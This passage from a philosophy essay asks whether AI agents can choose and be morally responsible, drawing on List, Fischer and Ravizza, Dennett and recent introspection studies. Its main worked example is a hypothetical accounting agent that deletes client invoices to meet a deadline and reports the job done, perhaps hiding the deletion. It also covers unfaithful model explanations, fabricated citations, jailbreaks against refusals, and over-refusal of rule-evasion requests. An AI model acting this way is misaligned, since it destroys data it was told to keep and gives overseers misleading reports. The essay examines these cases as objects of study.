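At temperature 1 the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 is 0.67. At temperature 0.5 the scores become 4, 2 and 0 and the powers 54.60, 7.39 and 1, so the leading word becomes more likely. (The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The program then uses a random number to pick the word. Engineers can also restrict the draw, for instance to the smallest set of words whose probabilities together exceed 0.9. At temperature 1 that would rule out "delete", because "keep" and "move" together have a probability of 0.91.

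Without that restriction, the agent would write "delete" in about 9% of runs at temperature 1. Its instructions and scores are the same in every run, and only the random number differs. Keshet is right that such a draw isn't a choice, and List would agree, since he denies that free will needs unpredictability.

But the draw isn't essential. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the word with the highest score instead of drawing one, and the agent may still keep one file and delete another. The computation that sets the scores must explain that difference. Suppose the agent writes that the user has no other copy of the file. If this sentence lowers the score of "delete" from 0 to −4, the probability of "delete" at temperature 1 falls from 0.09 to about 0.002. A consideration that would give a person a reason to keep the file has made the agent less likely to delete it.

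Keshet discusses this possibility in an appendix, as an objection from compatibilism. He grants that free will may need only the right kind of responsiveness to reasons, but denies that transformers have it, since they don't recognise reasons as reasons and statistical correlations govern their behaviour. This seems too quick, because a network might weigh reasons through learned correlations, much as a person presumably weighs them through learned connections between neurons. To rule this out, we would need to know whether the missing copy lowers the score of "delete" only in familiar phrasings or whenever it is relevant.

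He extends the point to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. He has a good case for methods that generate several answers and take the most frequent one, since counting answers isn't the same as making up one's mind. It is less clear whether the point holds when a model writes one long chain of steps and each step changes the scores of everything after it.

A choice might also belong to a whole course of action instead of a single word. List imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long period and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance, and he treats this as one long phase of choosing. We could test the idea by giving the coding agent the same repair a hundred times with different random numbers. Suppose the wording and the order of the steps vary every time, but in 95 runs the agent fixes the fault and spares the file.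 The random numbers would explain the wording, but the agent's goal would better explain the repair. If the file's survival varied with the random numbers, it would be hard to argue that the agent chose to spare it.

### Training

Keshet's fourth premise rests partly on how transformers learn. He says that during training, a transformer learns to predict each piece of a text, mostly human writing, from the true preceding text and never from its own output. Sampling starts only after training. The training objective rewards matching statistical regularities in language, whether or not the text is true. He infers that the model's competence is pattern recognition without any grasp of meaning.

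This fairly describes the first stage of training, but reasoning models go through further stages. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If three of eight attempts at a maths problem reach the right answer, the network becomes more likely to produce text like those three. In this stage, sampling is part of training, the model learns from its own output, and the objective rewards correct answers, at least where something checks them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists the stages for one open model, OLMo-3.1-32B: text prediction, imitation of good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

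The correction leaves much of Keshet's argument intact. His first three premises aren't about training, and the fourth could still be true, since a system can learn from its own attempts without taking them as its own. AlphaZero learned from its own games, but its developers decided what counted as winning. Keshet does now need grounds other than the training objective for holding that a model's states mean nothing to it and that it doesn't take its outputs as its own.

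### Whose meaning?

Keshet draws on the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad for the claim about meaning. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get sensible answers back, but the man understands neither. Searle concluded that following formal rules isn't enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Harnad asked in 1990 how symbols can mean anything if only other symbols define them. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would have the same difficulty. He thought some symbols must connect to perception and action.

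Keshet uses Searle's argument and Harnad's problem together, but they have different consequences for AI. Searle's argument applies to every program, so adding a camera or changing the training method wouldn't help. Harnad's problem has a remedy, and some AI systems have part of it. Many models now take in images and sound, and an AI agent that claims its code works can run the code and read the error message. Keshet replies that models with several kinds of input still rely too heavily on text and describe things that aren't in the picture. This is evidence that their grounding is weak, but not that they have none. An agent that reads the error message, withdraws its claim and rewrites the code looks more like a person who was mistaken than like a broken thermometer.

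Two more objections in Keshet's appendix concern meaning. Functionalists think a state is a belief because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs wouldn't make a system's states meaningful for the system. But functionalists usually care about the causes and effects of states inside the system too, so this answers only the weakest form of their view. He also argues, against the intentional stance, that treating a system as if it had beliefs doesn't give it any, but List's realist version of the stance already allows for this.

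Levinstein and Herrmann argue that accurate internal representations would help a model predict text, which is a reason not to draw conclusions about meaning from training alone. A training objective rewards a network for doing something well, but it doesn't determine which internal states the network uses to do it. Similarly, natural selection rewards reproduction rather than truth, yet it produced animals with beliefs. To find out whether a model has beliefs, researchers can look for states that carry information about the world and check whether changing them changes what the model does.

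Some experiments give a model a prompt that contradicts what it has learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model favoured each answer internally, and asked it to predict these measurements from examples. When they added the internal pattern for the false answer, the model's predictions shifted. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that such patterns affect behaviour, but deny that the model is observing its own beliefs. They trained simple classifiers that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing from inside the model's later layers. These classifiers did as well as the models or better. On one measure, a classifier was right 50% of the time, against 46% for Llama 3 70B. So a model might have states that work as beliefs without knowing that it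 has them. Such states would help it meet Keshet's demand for intentionality, but not his demand that an agent take its actions as its own.

### Commitment as a social standing

Keshet treats commitment as something an agent undertakes in its own mind. The philosopher Robert Brandom treats it as a social status, which people have in relation to one another, and Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this idea to language models. Suppose a woman tells a friend that the last train leaves at eleven. This commits her to the claim, so the friend may rely on her, ask how she knows, and complain if the train left at ten. If she read the timetable, she is also entitled to the claim. Each keeps track of what the other is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. Fenoglio argues that people assess a model's outputs in this way, but that the model doesn't keep score,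 undertakes no commitments, and bears no consequences when its claims turn out badly.

On this view, no experiment on a model could show that it commits itself, because commitment depends on the model's position in a practice. Fenoglio concludes that even very good results on introspection wouldn't give a model that position. He leaves open whether future institutions could.

This concession means that people could one day admit AI systems to the practice, and we would then need to ask whether they were right to. The answer presumably depends on what the systems can do. A company could list a thermostat as a party to its contracts, but that wouldn't make the thermostat able to keep a promise. Evidence about capacities therefore still matters on the social account, though the account does explain why the capacities might not be enough.

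Models already produce sophisticated moral arguments, and the remaining objection in Keshet's appendix is that this shows moral agency. He replies that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. Inconsistency alone is weak evidence against moral agency, since people are inconsistent too. The more serious difficulty is that a model usually has no record of earlier conversations, so it can hardly keep or break a commitment it made in one. AI agents that keep notes between tasks are a better case, because users can confront an agent with what it wrote last week and see whether that makes any difference.

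### Telling one's own acts from others'

Experiments can partly answer whether a model takes its outputs as its own. The most relevant one is in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), work at Anthropic that first appeared in 2025. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the model's answer himself with a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident.

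In other trials he added the model's internal pattern for "bread" while it processed the sentence, before the planted answer. The model then accepted the word as intended more often, and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the planted word didn't have this effect, and adding an unrelated word's pattern couldn't explain the result. Lindsey used fifty pairs of sentences and words, and found the strongest effect in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

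This is some evidence against Keshet's claim that a transformer's outputs involve no self-reference. Whether the model accepts a word seems to depend partly on what the network had been preparing to produce, which is a little like checking an action against a remembered intention. But this falls well short of commitment, because the experimenter could make the model accept a word it hadn't produced, and the accompanying explanation was false.

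In a better-known experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might insert a "thought" into its network and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. An answer counted as a success only if it reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, so that the model couldn't have inferred the insertion from its own text.

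Later experiments suggest a narrower ability. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for each task, Qwen3-235B reported an insertion in 53.9% of trials but named the right concept in only 13.9%. Of its wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". At one setting, with a concept inserted, it also claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, though it reported inserted thoughts more often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it is.

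Singh and colleagues doubt that the models can even recognize an insertion as an insertion. They added trials in which they left the network unaltered and instead told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B could tell an insertion from no insertion, but when it also had the option of reporting a manipulated prompt, it performed near chance and tended to report an inserted thought. They conclude only that the existing evidence doesn't establish self-monitoring, and they had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested. Still, a system that can't tell an instruction in its prompt from interference with its network has little basis for saying which of its acts come from itself.

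Any such ability seems to come from the later stages of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a version of Gemma 3 27B trained only to predict text reported an insertion about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a real difference between the two cases appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, a stage that Keshet's account of training leaves out. When the researchers removed from Gemma the internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. A model's denial that it notices anything inside itself may therefore be partly a habit from training, and poor evidence that there is nothing to notice.

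Inserted thoughts are artificial, so it is useful to know whether the components that detect them also do anything in normal operation. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that the components that detect anomalies also help a model report its ordinary internal signals. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers changed a model's hidden states without changing the visible text, and identified components that influence whether the model reports a change and where it says the change occurred. They favour a functional interpretation, in which the network processes information about its own state before it answers.

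A model has what philosophers call privileged access if it knows something about itself that an outsider couldn't work out from its behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on this mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. Models also do badly at reporting their temperature, the setting from the sampling example. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), their reports follow the style of the text they have produced, which any reader can see, and not the actual setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable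 conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

These failures may occur because ordinary training never lets a model observe its own internal states, as Geiping points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026). He trained open models to report these states, for example by saying which of a layer's sub-networks had ranked highest for a given word. One of the models has 256 sub-networks per layer, so guessing would almost never work. He finds that models can learn to make such reports without losing other abilities, which counts against the idea that the transformer design prevents self-knowledge. But knowing which of her neurons fired doesn't make a person the owner of her actions, so success on this task doesn't show that a model owns its actions either.

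Responsibility usually concerns whole actions, and the evidence that models recognise these as their own is weaker. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models whether they had written the assistant's part in records of software repairs. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim the successful repairs than the failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successes. The researchers attribute much of the models' apparent skill at this task to superficial cues. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of whether models recognise their own output. But one of its prompts tells the model to look for a sudden change of style or someone else's voice, which an outside reader could also detect. A correct answer therefore wouldn't by itself show that the model had recognised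 an act as its own.

### Stated reasons and real ones

A model's explanation of its action might be a sign that the action was its own, but only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer. Reasoning models can write convincing explanations that are not faithful. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to pick A, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

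Results like these make it risky to treat a model's explanation as its actual reason, but they don't show that the model had no reason or made no choice. As Singh and colleagues note, people often make up explanations of their own behaviour too. In a classic 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but when asked, they denied that its position had influenced them. We usually conclude that they were wrong about why they chose it, not that they made no choice.

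A false explanation is more worrying when it concerns something important, but we can sometimes check such explanations. If a man says he is staying in a city for his job but stays after the job ends, we have reason to doubt his explanation. With an AI agent, researchers can apply List's test for causal control to the stated reason. Suppose the coding agent writes that it is keeping the old file because the user has no other copy. Researchers can give the user a copy, change nothing else, and run the agent several more times. If it now consistently deletes the file, the missing copy was probably part of its reason for keeping it.

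## Is the capacity to choose enough for moral responsibility?

Premise 3 holds that whatever can choose is morally responsible for what it chooses. Taken literally, it is almost certainly false. List's great apes are one counterexample, and small children are another. A three-year-old who pushes her brother off a chair to get the seat has made a choice. Her parents may scold her, mostly so that she will learn, but they don't blame her as they would an adult. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, point out that societies already include agents like this and keep them out of "positions of responsibility", where someone acts unsupervised and can do serious harm, as when driving a car.

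Dennett suggests that the kinds of free will worth wanting are the ones that underwrite moral responsibility. If we likewise call something a choice only when it is enough for responsibility, premise 3 is true by definition. But then apes and small children don't choose, and we need a new reason to think that intelligence brings choice in this stronger sense. List separates free will from responsibility. Free will in his sense helps to describe and explain what an agent does, while responsibility is a normative matter. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) merges the two. It grades the moral agency of intelligent systems by a functional definition of free will, and concedes that this may attribute some moral agency even to thermostats.

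Premise 3 must therefore say that whatever can choose and has some further capacity is responsible. List proposes moral cognition as this further capacity. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* also treats his three conditions as necessary but insufficient, and requires that an agent be able to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. Other philosophers have described the missing capacity in more detail, and it helps to apply their accounts to a single case.

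Suppose an accounting firm tells an AI agent to move a client's files to a new system by six o'clock without losing any data. At half past five the transfer is still failing because the new system rejects the format of 300 old invoices. The agent writes in its notes that the transfer would finish without them, deletes them, and reports the job done. Months later the client needs the invoices for a tax dispute, and nobody can recover them. By List's conditions, the agent may well have chosen to delete them, since it had a goal, could have asked for more time instead, and wouldn't have deleted them without that goal. If so, is it also to blame?

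### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of the missing capacity. They hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a "mechanism", such as ordinary deliberation, that is their own and responds to reasons. Responding to reasons requires both receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them.

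Fischer and Ravizza set a much higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. To be receptive, an agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral. Someone who thinks that $1,000 is too much for a ticket but $2,000 is fine doesn't understand how a price counts as a reason not to buy. Reactivity requires only that, in at least one possible situation, the same mechanism would lead the agent to do otherwise because there was good reason to. This explains why weakness of will is no excuse. A man who drives home drunk even though he knows he shouldn't would presumably have taken a taxi if a police officer had been standing by his car.

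The accounting agent may therefore respond to reasons even though it deleted the invoices, because every wrongdoer fails to act on a good reason. As with the coding agent and its old file, researchers could change the reasons and run the task again, replacing the invoices with duplicates, medical records, or papers the client has said she needs in court. If the agent deletes the duplicates and spares whatever matters to the client, however the files are labelled, it seems receptive to her interests. If it spares medical records but deletes a will, it has probably just learned to spare medical records.

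The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own is harder to apply. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which involves coming to see themselves as having effects on the world and as fair targets for other people's reactions. Children normally do this as they grow up. An AI agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones has had little opportunity to do so.

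Kasirzadeh and McGeer reach a similar account through the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished skills from habits. A skilled person, Ryle wrote, is able "to regulate one's actions and not merely to be well-regulated". A mountaineer adjusts to ice she has never met before, while someone who is merely in the habit of taking a certain path may take it in a flood. Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that older AI programs, which applied rules that people had written, took no part in developing their own abilities. Systems trained by reinforcement learning at least acquire theirs by acting and getting feedback. Such a system would be responsible in a basic sense, they think, if it could do these things:

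- regulate its behaviour by its understanding of how it ought to perform
- give reasons for what it does
- treat correction as pointing to reasons that it had missed

The capacity to choose isn't yet moral responsibility. A chess program might grasp why a move loses without grasping why it is wrong to cheat. Kasirzadeh and McGeer therefore treat responsiveness to moral reasons as a further step. They find it plausible that reacting to feedback and responding to reasons differ in degree, or that sufficiently complex sensitivity will require a system to represent its reasons. If so, greater intelligence might bring reasons-responsiveness with it, and the three-step argument could get from intelligence to a basic kind of responsibility.

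It is less clear whether the route leads to moral responsibility. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether corrective feedback could teach a system moral reasons the way it teaches other skills, or whether learning them requires human emotions. Some people with psychopathy are highly intelligent and can recite moral rules, yet seem unmoved by them, which suggests that intelligence alone may not be enough. But psychologists dispute how much such people fail to understand and how much they don't care. Correcting the accounting agent would give us better evidence. If the firm mentioned only invoices and the agent then asked before deleting a client's emails, it would have learned something about why the original deletion was wrong.

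### Judgment, evidence and control

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit state three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for holding an agent responsible. Dai quotes them and applies them to language models:

- Normative significance: the agent faces a choice that could involve doing something good or bad, right or wrong.
- Judgmental capacity: it has the understanding and the evidence needed to judge the options.
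- Relevant control: it has the control needed to choose between them.

Dai's main doubt is about control. A model that writes "A is better than B" hasn't done A, and if it controls only its text, we could hold it responsible for particular pieces of text but not for the wider patterns of harm they add up to. This is a good objection to blaming a chatbot for what happens after the conversation ends, but a much weaker objection to blaming the accounting agent, which had permission to delete files and did so.

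The choice was also significant, so the case depends on judgmental capacity. Lacking evidence is different from lacking understanding. Suppose the agent had read a false note in the system that every file had a backup. It would then have lacked the evidence to see what it was doing, and we would excuse a human clerk who had read the same note. But that excuse would cover only one act, whereas the three-year-old is exempt from blame in general because she doesn't understand enough. Even if the agent had an excuse, we would still not know whether it was exempt, which is what premise 3 is about.

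### HAL's guilty mind

Dennett's essay *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997) is about HAL, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. According to Dennett, a guilty mind requires higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about beliefs, desires about desires, and so on. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov that year, could be said to have beliefs about the board, but Dennett saw little sign that it had higher-order ones. He saw no reason in principle why a later machine couldn't have them.

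The ability to represent one's own desires and other people's minds would matter for responsibility because an agent that can't represent its own desire to finish on time can't ask whether that desire is worth acting on. If it can't represent what the client believes and wants, it can hardly understand that it has let her down. In the accounting case, we may learn more from the report than from the deletion. If the agent left the invoices out of its report because it expected the firm to object, it was trying to manage what the firm would think. If it simply wrote the sort of report that usually follows a finished transfer, it had no such belief about the firm. We could find out by telling the agent in advance that the firm doesn't mind losing old invoices, because an agent that was hiding the deletion would then have no reason to leave it out.

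Even with higher-order intentionality, though, the capacity to choose isn't enough for moral responsibility. A confidence trickster is very good at working out what other people believe, and a system might learn to do the same without giving their interests any weight. Dennett calls higher-order intentionality a necessary condition, and it fits best as part of the judgmental capacity that List and Pettit require.

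### The argument from corporations

Even if responsibility requires all this understanding, corporations seem to show that non-humans can be responsible. People blame an oil company for a spill and demand an explanation from it, and they don't always mean that a particular employee did wrong. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List points out that corporations and AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents that can make a difference to the social world. He tentatively defends the view that some AI systems could, under certain conditions, be responsible as corporations are.

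A reader may suspect that "the company decided" is only shorthand for what its members decided. List and Pettit's work on voting shows that it needn't be. Suppose that a company's policy is to delete records if they are obsolete and the client has agreed, and that three directors disagree about the facts:

| | Are the records obsolete? | Has the client agreed? | Should we delete them? |
|---|---|---|---|
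| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and applies its policy to the results, the company deletes the records. That decision follows from the company's procedure, even though two of the three directors think the company shouldn't delete them.

Critics object that a corporation's moral capacity comes from the people in it. The directors understand what consent is and why it matters. If we replaced them with three coins, the procedure would still produce decisions, but nobody would think the company understood anything about consent. An AI system has learned from the writing of people who understood consent, but it has no such people inside it to make the judgments.

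I think the objection succeeds against the simple form of the argument. Corporations show that a responsible agent need not be a single human being, and that its decisions can differ from those of any person involved. They leave open whether moral understanding can exist without human minds to supply it. But List doesn't assume that every AI system would qualify as a responsible agent, and an intentional agent without moral capacities would not. In the same paper, List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

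### Accountable but not responsible

According to *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020), the standard concept of a moral agent requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness. Floridi and Sanders instead propose a "mind-less morality", which avoids the question of understanding. They use "autonomy" to mean only that an agent can change its state without an outside prompt, and "adaptability" to mean that it can change the rules by which it does so. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer decides to consider. A program that looks like a fixed mechanism to someone reading its code may look adaptable to someone who sees only its behaviour.

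They then distinguish two meanings of "responsibility". In their sense, an agent is accountable if it is the source of a morally good or bad action, and responsible only if it also has the right mental states. A search-and-rescue dog that saves a child's life while treating the search as a game is the source of something good but hardly deserves moral praise. When an artificial agent is the source of something bad, people can modify, disconnect or delete it.

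By this standard, the accounting agent is accountable for the lost invoices. This conclusion is useful because it directs the firm's attention to the agent's behaviour as well as to the manager who gave it the task. But it is much weaker than accountability in Shoemaker's sense, which includes fitting blame and a duty to repair the harm. Holding the agent accountable in this weaker sense is similar to replacing a faulty brake after a crash, and the main difference is that the agent can adapt. Adopting Floridi and Sanders's proposal therefore doesn't repair premise 3, because it calls such agents "moral agents" without claiming that they are responsible.

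### Can a system built to optimise respond to norms?

So far it remains possible that an AI system could one day meet the stronger accounts. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no system of the present kind ever will. The target is language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which each answer's score is a single number from a second network that has learned to predict people's preferences. The argument runs roughly as follows:

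1. An agent that responds to norms treats some boundaries as fixed, so that no amount of anything else makes up for crossing them.
2. It also has an alarm that stops it at such a boundary without calculating whether stopping pays.
3. Training combines all of a model's values into one number, so every boundary has its price.
4. The model always produces its highest-scoring output, so it never really stops.
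5. Such a model therefore can't respond to norms, and is an instrument rather than an agent.

Sarma defends the second premise with a regress. If an agent had to use reasoning to detect that its reasoning had gone wrong, it would be relying on the same faulty process, and would need another monitor to check the first. The alarm must work more like pain, which makes you pull your hand off a stove before you think about it. For the third premise, Sarma imagines a system in which accuracy adds 100 to the reward. The system will give up accuracy whenever doing so adds 101 for user satisfaction. Sarma sees this pattern in flattery and invented facts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case, lawyers submitted citations that ChatGPT had made up, and ChatGPT told them the cases were real when they asked.

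The third premise doesn't follow from the use of a single number. Suppose that user satisfaction runs from 0 to 10 and that honesty is worth 11. The least pleasing honest answer scores 11 and the most pleasing lie scores 10, so a system that maximises the total never lies to please anyone. Sarma's example works only because satisfaction can rise past 100. Giving honesty a large enough value has the same effect whenever the number of possible outputs is finite, as it is for text of limited length. Sarma rejects infinite penalties and strict orders of priority, partly because they still belong to the logic of maximising, but that is a different objection from the claim that a large enough gain can outweigh any boundary.

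The fourth premise has a deeper problem. Sarma expects the objection that humans are products of optimisation too, and replies that evolution selected for reproduction but produced creatures that follow their own internal logic and don't calculate their reproductive success. This is a good reply, but it seems to apply equally to language models. The network that scores answers during training normally isn't running when someone uses the finished model. The model produces text from what it has learned, and the probabilities of its next words aren't rewards. As with beliefs, we can't tell from the training method alone whether a model has learned something that works as a fixed boundary.

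Sarma rejects redescribing human choices as optimisation, on the ground that the language of optimisation is flexible enough to fit any behaviour. If so, it can't show that models lack something that people have. Sarma could say that a model which refuses a request is still only producing its most favoured output, but someone could equally say that a pilot who aborts a landing does whatever her brain is most strongly disposed to do.

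The first two premises also demand too much. Most people think it right to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, and a strict utilitarian is willing to weigh any good against any other, yet none of them seem incapable of responding to norms. The alarm has a different problem. Sarma says that norms, unlike rules, apply to new situations that no list could anticipate. To recognise a violation in such a situation, an agent must work out what is at stake, and a reflex like the one that saves your hand from the stove can't do that.

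Users do talk current models out of refusals with cleverly written prompts, so the boundaries that training produces are often weaker than they look. The accounting firm shouldn't assume that its agent will follow an instruction to keep all data when a deadline approaches. The firm has reason to test the agent under pressure, and perhaps to take away its permission to delete data. But the success of such prompts doesn't prove that training could never produce a reliable boundary.

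### What models do with their moral judgments

Researchers have begun to test whether models recognise moral reasons and whether those reasons affect what they do. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models on scenarios in which two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that Patient B has a habit that can damage the kidneys, such as smoking or heavy drinking. Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every version of the scenario in ten separate sessions. The human answers used for comparison came from an earlier study.

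| | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Patient B is responsible for the habit (1 to 5) | 4.43 | 4.42 |
| Patient B is responsible for the kidney failure (1 to 5) | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| Patient B is responsible for missing the transplant (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Deciding on the basis of the habit would be unfair (1 to 7) | 5.61 | 3.90 |
| Gave the kidney to Patient A | 9.4% with extended reasoning, 24.7% without | 67.6% |

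The models judged responsibility much as people did but mostly didn't act on the judgment, leaving the decision to chance in 82.6% of trials. They may still be able to connect judgment and action, since someone can think that a smoker is responsible for his illness and also think that hospitals shouldn't ration care by blame. Hosseini and colleagues interpret the results this way, as a competing norm of fairness. They examined the written reasoning from cases where a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random. In most of it, the model acknowledged his responsibility but set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, but the models also preferred an equal chance when the experimenters described it in other words, such as flipping a coin.

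The models' responses to changes in the scenarios are better evidence of receptivity. When Patient B had given up the habit after the diagnosis, the models' average rating of his responsibility for missing the transplant fell from 3.81 to 2.92, but their rating of his responsibility for the habit itself barely changed, from 4.49 to 4.37. This makes sense, because giving up smoking doesn't undo the years of smoking, and the human ratings followed the same pattern. The models also took account of what the patients could have known. Without extended reasoning, they gave the kidney to Patient A in 37.4% of trials when both patients had known the risk, but in only 12.6% when neither could easily have found out. People's answers hardly changed between these two cases.

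A sceptic may say that the models are repeating what medical ethics textbooks say about informed choice. Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* reports a similar view from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who accepts that AI can produce the same decisions as humans but thinks the causal history of those decisions differs in important ways. A different history matters most if it leads to different behaviour in unfamiliar cases. A student who has memorised the answers to old exam papers usually fails when the questions change, and the kidney scenarios may be too similar to what the models have already seen to show whether they would fail too. The models' "decision" was also only an answer on a questionnaire and did not affect who received a kidney.

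When a user asks for help, by contrast, giving or refusing it is already a kind of action. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to help write 1,290 cases in which a user wants to get around a rule. Some rules are just. Others are unjust or absurd, come from an authority with no right to make them, are unfairly applied, or allow an exception in the user's situation. One user is a journalist living under authoritarian censorship. The researchers gave the cases to 18 configurations of models from seven families, and another model classified the answers without being told which model had written them.

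The models gave usable help with evading a rule in 24.6% of the cases where the rule didn't deserve obedience, against 4.2% where it did. Some of their caution may have been about dangerous information, but when Pattison and colleagues excluded every case that might involve such information, the models still refused 59.6% of requests to evade defective rules. In the remaining cases, the gap in help between defective and just rules widened to 33.3 percentage points. So the models as a group are somewhat sensitive to whether a rule deserves obedience. Individual models differ a great deal. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of requests to evade defective rules, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade just ones, so a high rate of help doesn't by itself show good judgment.

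In 57.5% of the defective-rule cases, the model discussed whether the flaw undermined the rule, according to the automated judge. The published percentages imply that models helped in about 26% of the cases where they discussed the flaw and about 23% of those where they didn't. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like receptivity to reasons with very little reactivity. The comparison is uncertain because human reviewers found that the judge counted too many answers as discussing the flaw, which would obscure any difference, and because the figures combine permissive and strict models.

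The model may also be refusing because it has only the user's word that the landlord's rule is discriminatory. A careful human adviser might hold back for the same reason. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could add a court ruling that strikes the rule down and see whether the model now helps. If it accepted the ruling, had no other objection and still refused, it would resemble the man who knows he shouldn't drive home drunk. He is responsible because the police officer's presence would have deterred him. Researchers would therefore have to find out whether any reason could change what the model does.

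## Must a responsible agent be conscious?

Suppose that the accounting agent responds well to moral reasons. It keeps whatever matters to the client, asks before deleting anything similar, and changes its plans when somebody gives it a good argument. It might do all this without being conscious, that is, without there being anything it is like to be the agent. The three-step argument leaves out consciousness, and many critics think this is its main gap.

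Philosophers distinguish two senses of "conscious". Information is "access conscious" if a system can use it in reasoning, memory and speech, and a state is "phenomenally conscious" if being in it feels like something. A responsible agent presumably needs access to the facts about what it is doing, and the dispute is about whether it must also have phenomenally conscious states.

List holds that consciousness in this second sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human but feels nothing, could have goals, options and control. A being that had experiences but never acted would be conscious without having free will. However, List also holds that free will isn't enough for responsibility, so a critic can accept his claims about zombies and still argue that responsibility requires consciousness. There are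 three reasons for requiring it: moral understanding may depend on feeling, punishment may have no point for something that can't suffer, and holding someone responsible may be a relation between beings with moral emotions.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that moral understanding depends on feeling. A moral zombie would act as people do in moral matters. It might give to charity or betray a friend, but it would never feel pain, sympathy or guilt. She thinks that algorithms already resemble such creatures in some of their functions, and that neither can be a moral agent. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

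1. A morally responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To do that, it must value things and understand what it is to harm or benefit someone.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value or understand in this way.
4. Algorithms can't feel pleasure or pain.
5. So algorithms aren't morally responsible.

In one of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the woman's pain was the zombie's reason, since the zombie has never felt pain. She thinks an agent needs only some experience of pleasure and pain, so someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

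If Véliz is right, an unfeeling system has almost no moral responsibility of any kind. It can't have moral reasons, so we can't fittingly ask it for them, which rules out answerability. It also has no values for its actions to express, which seems to rule out attributability.

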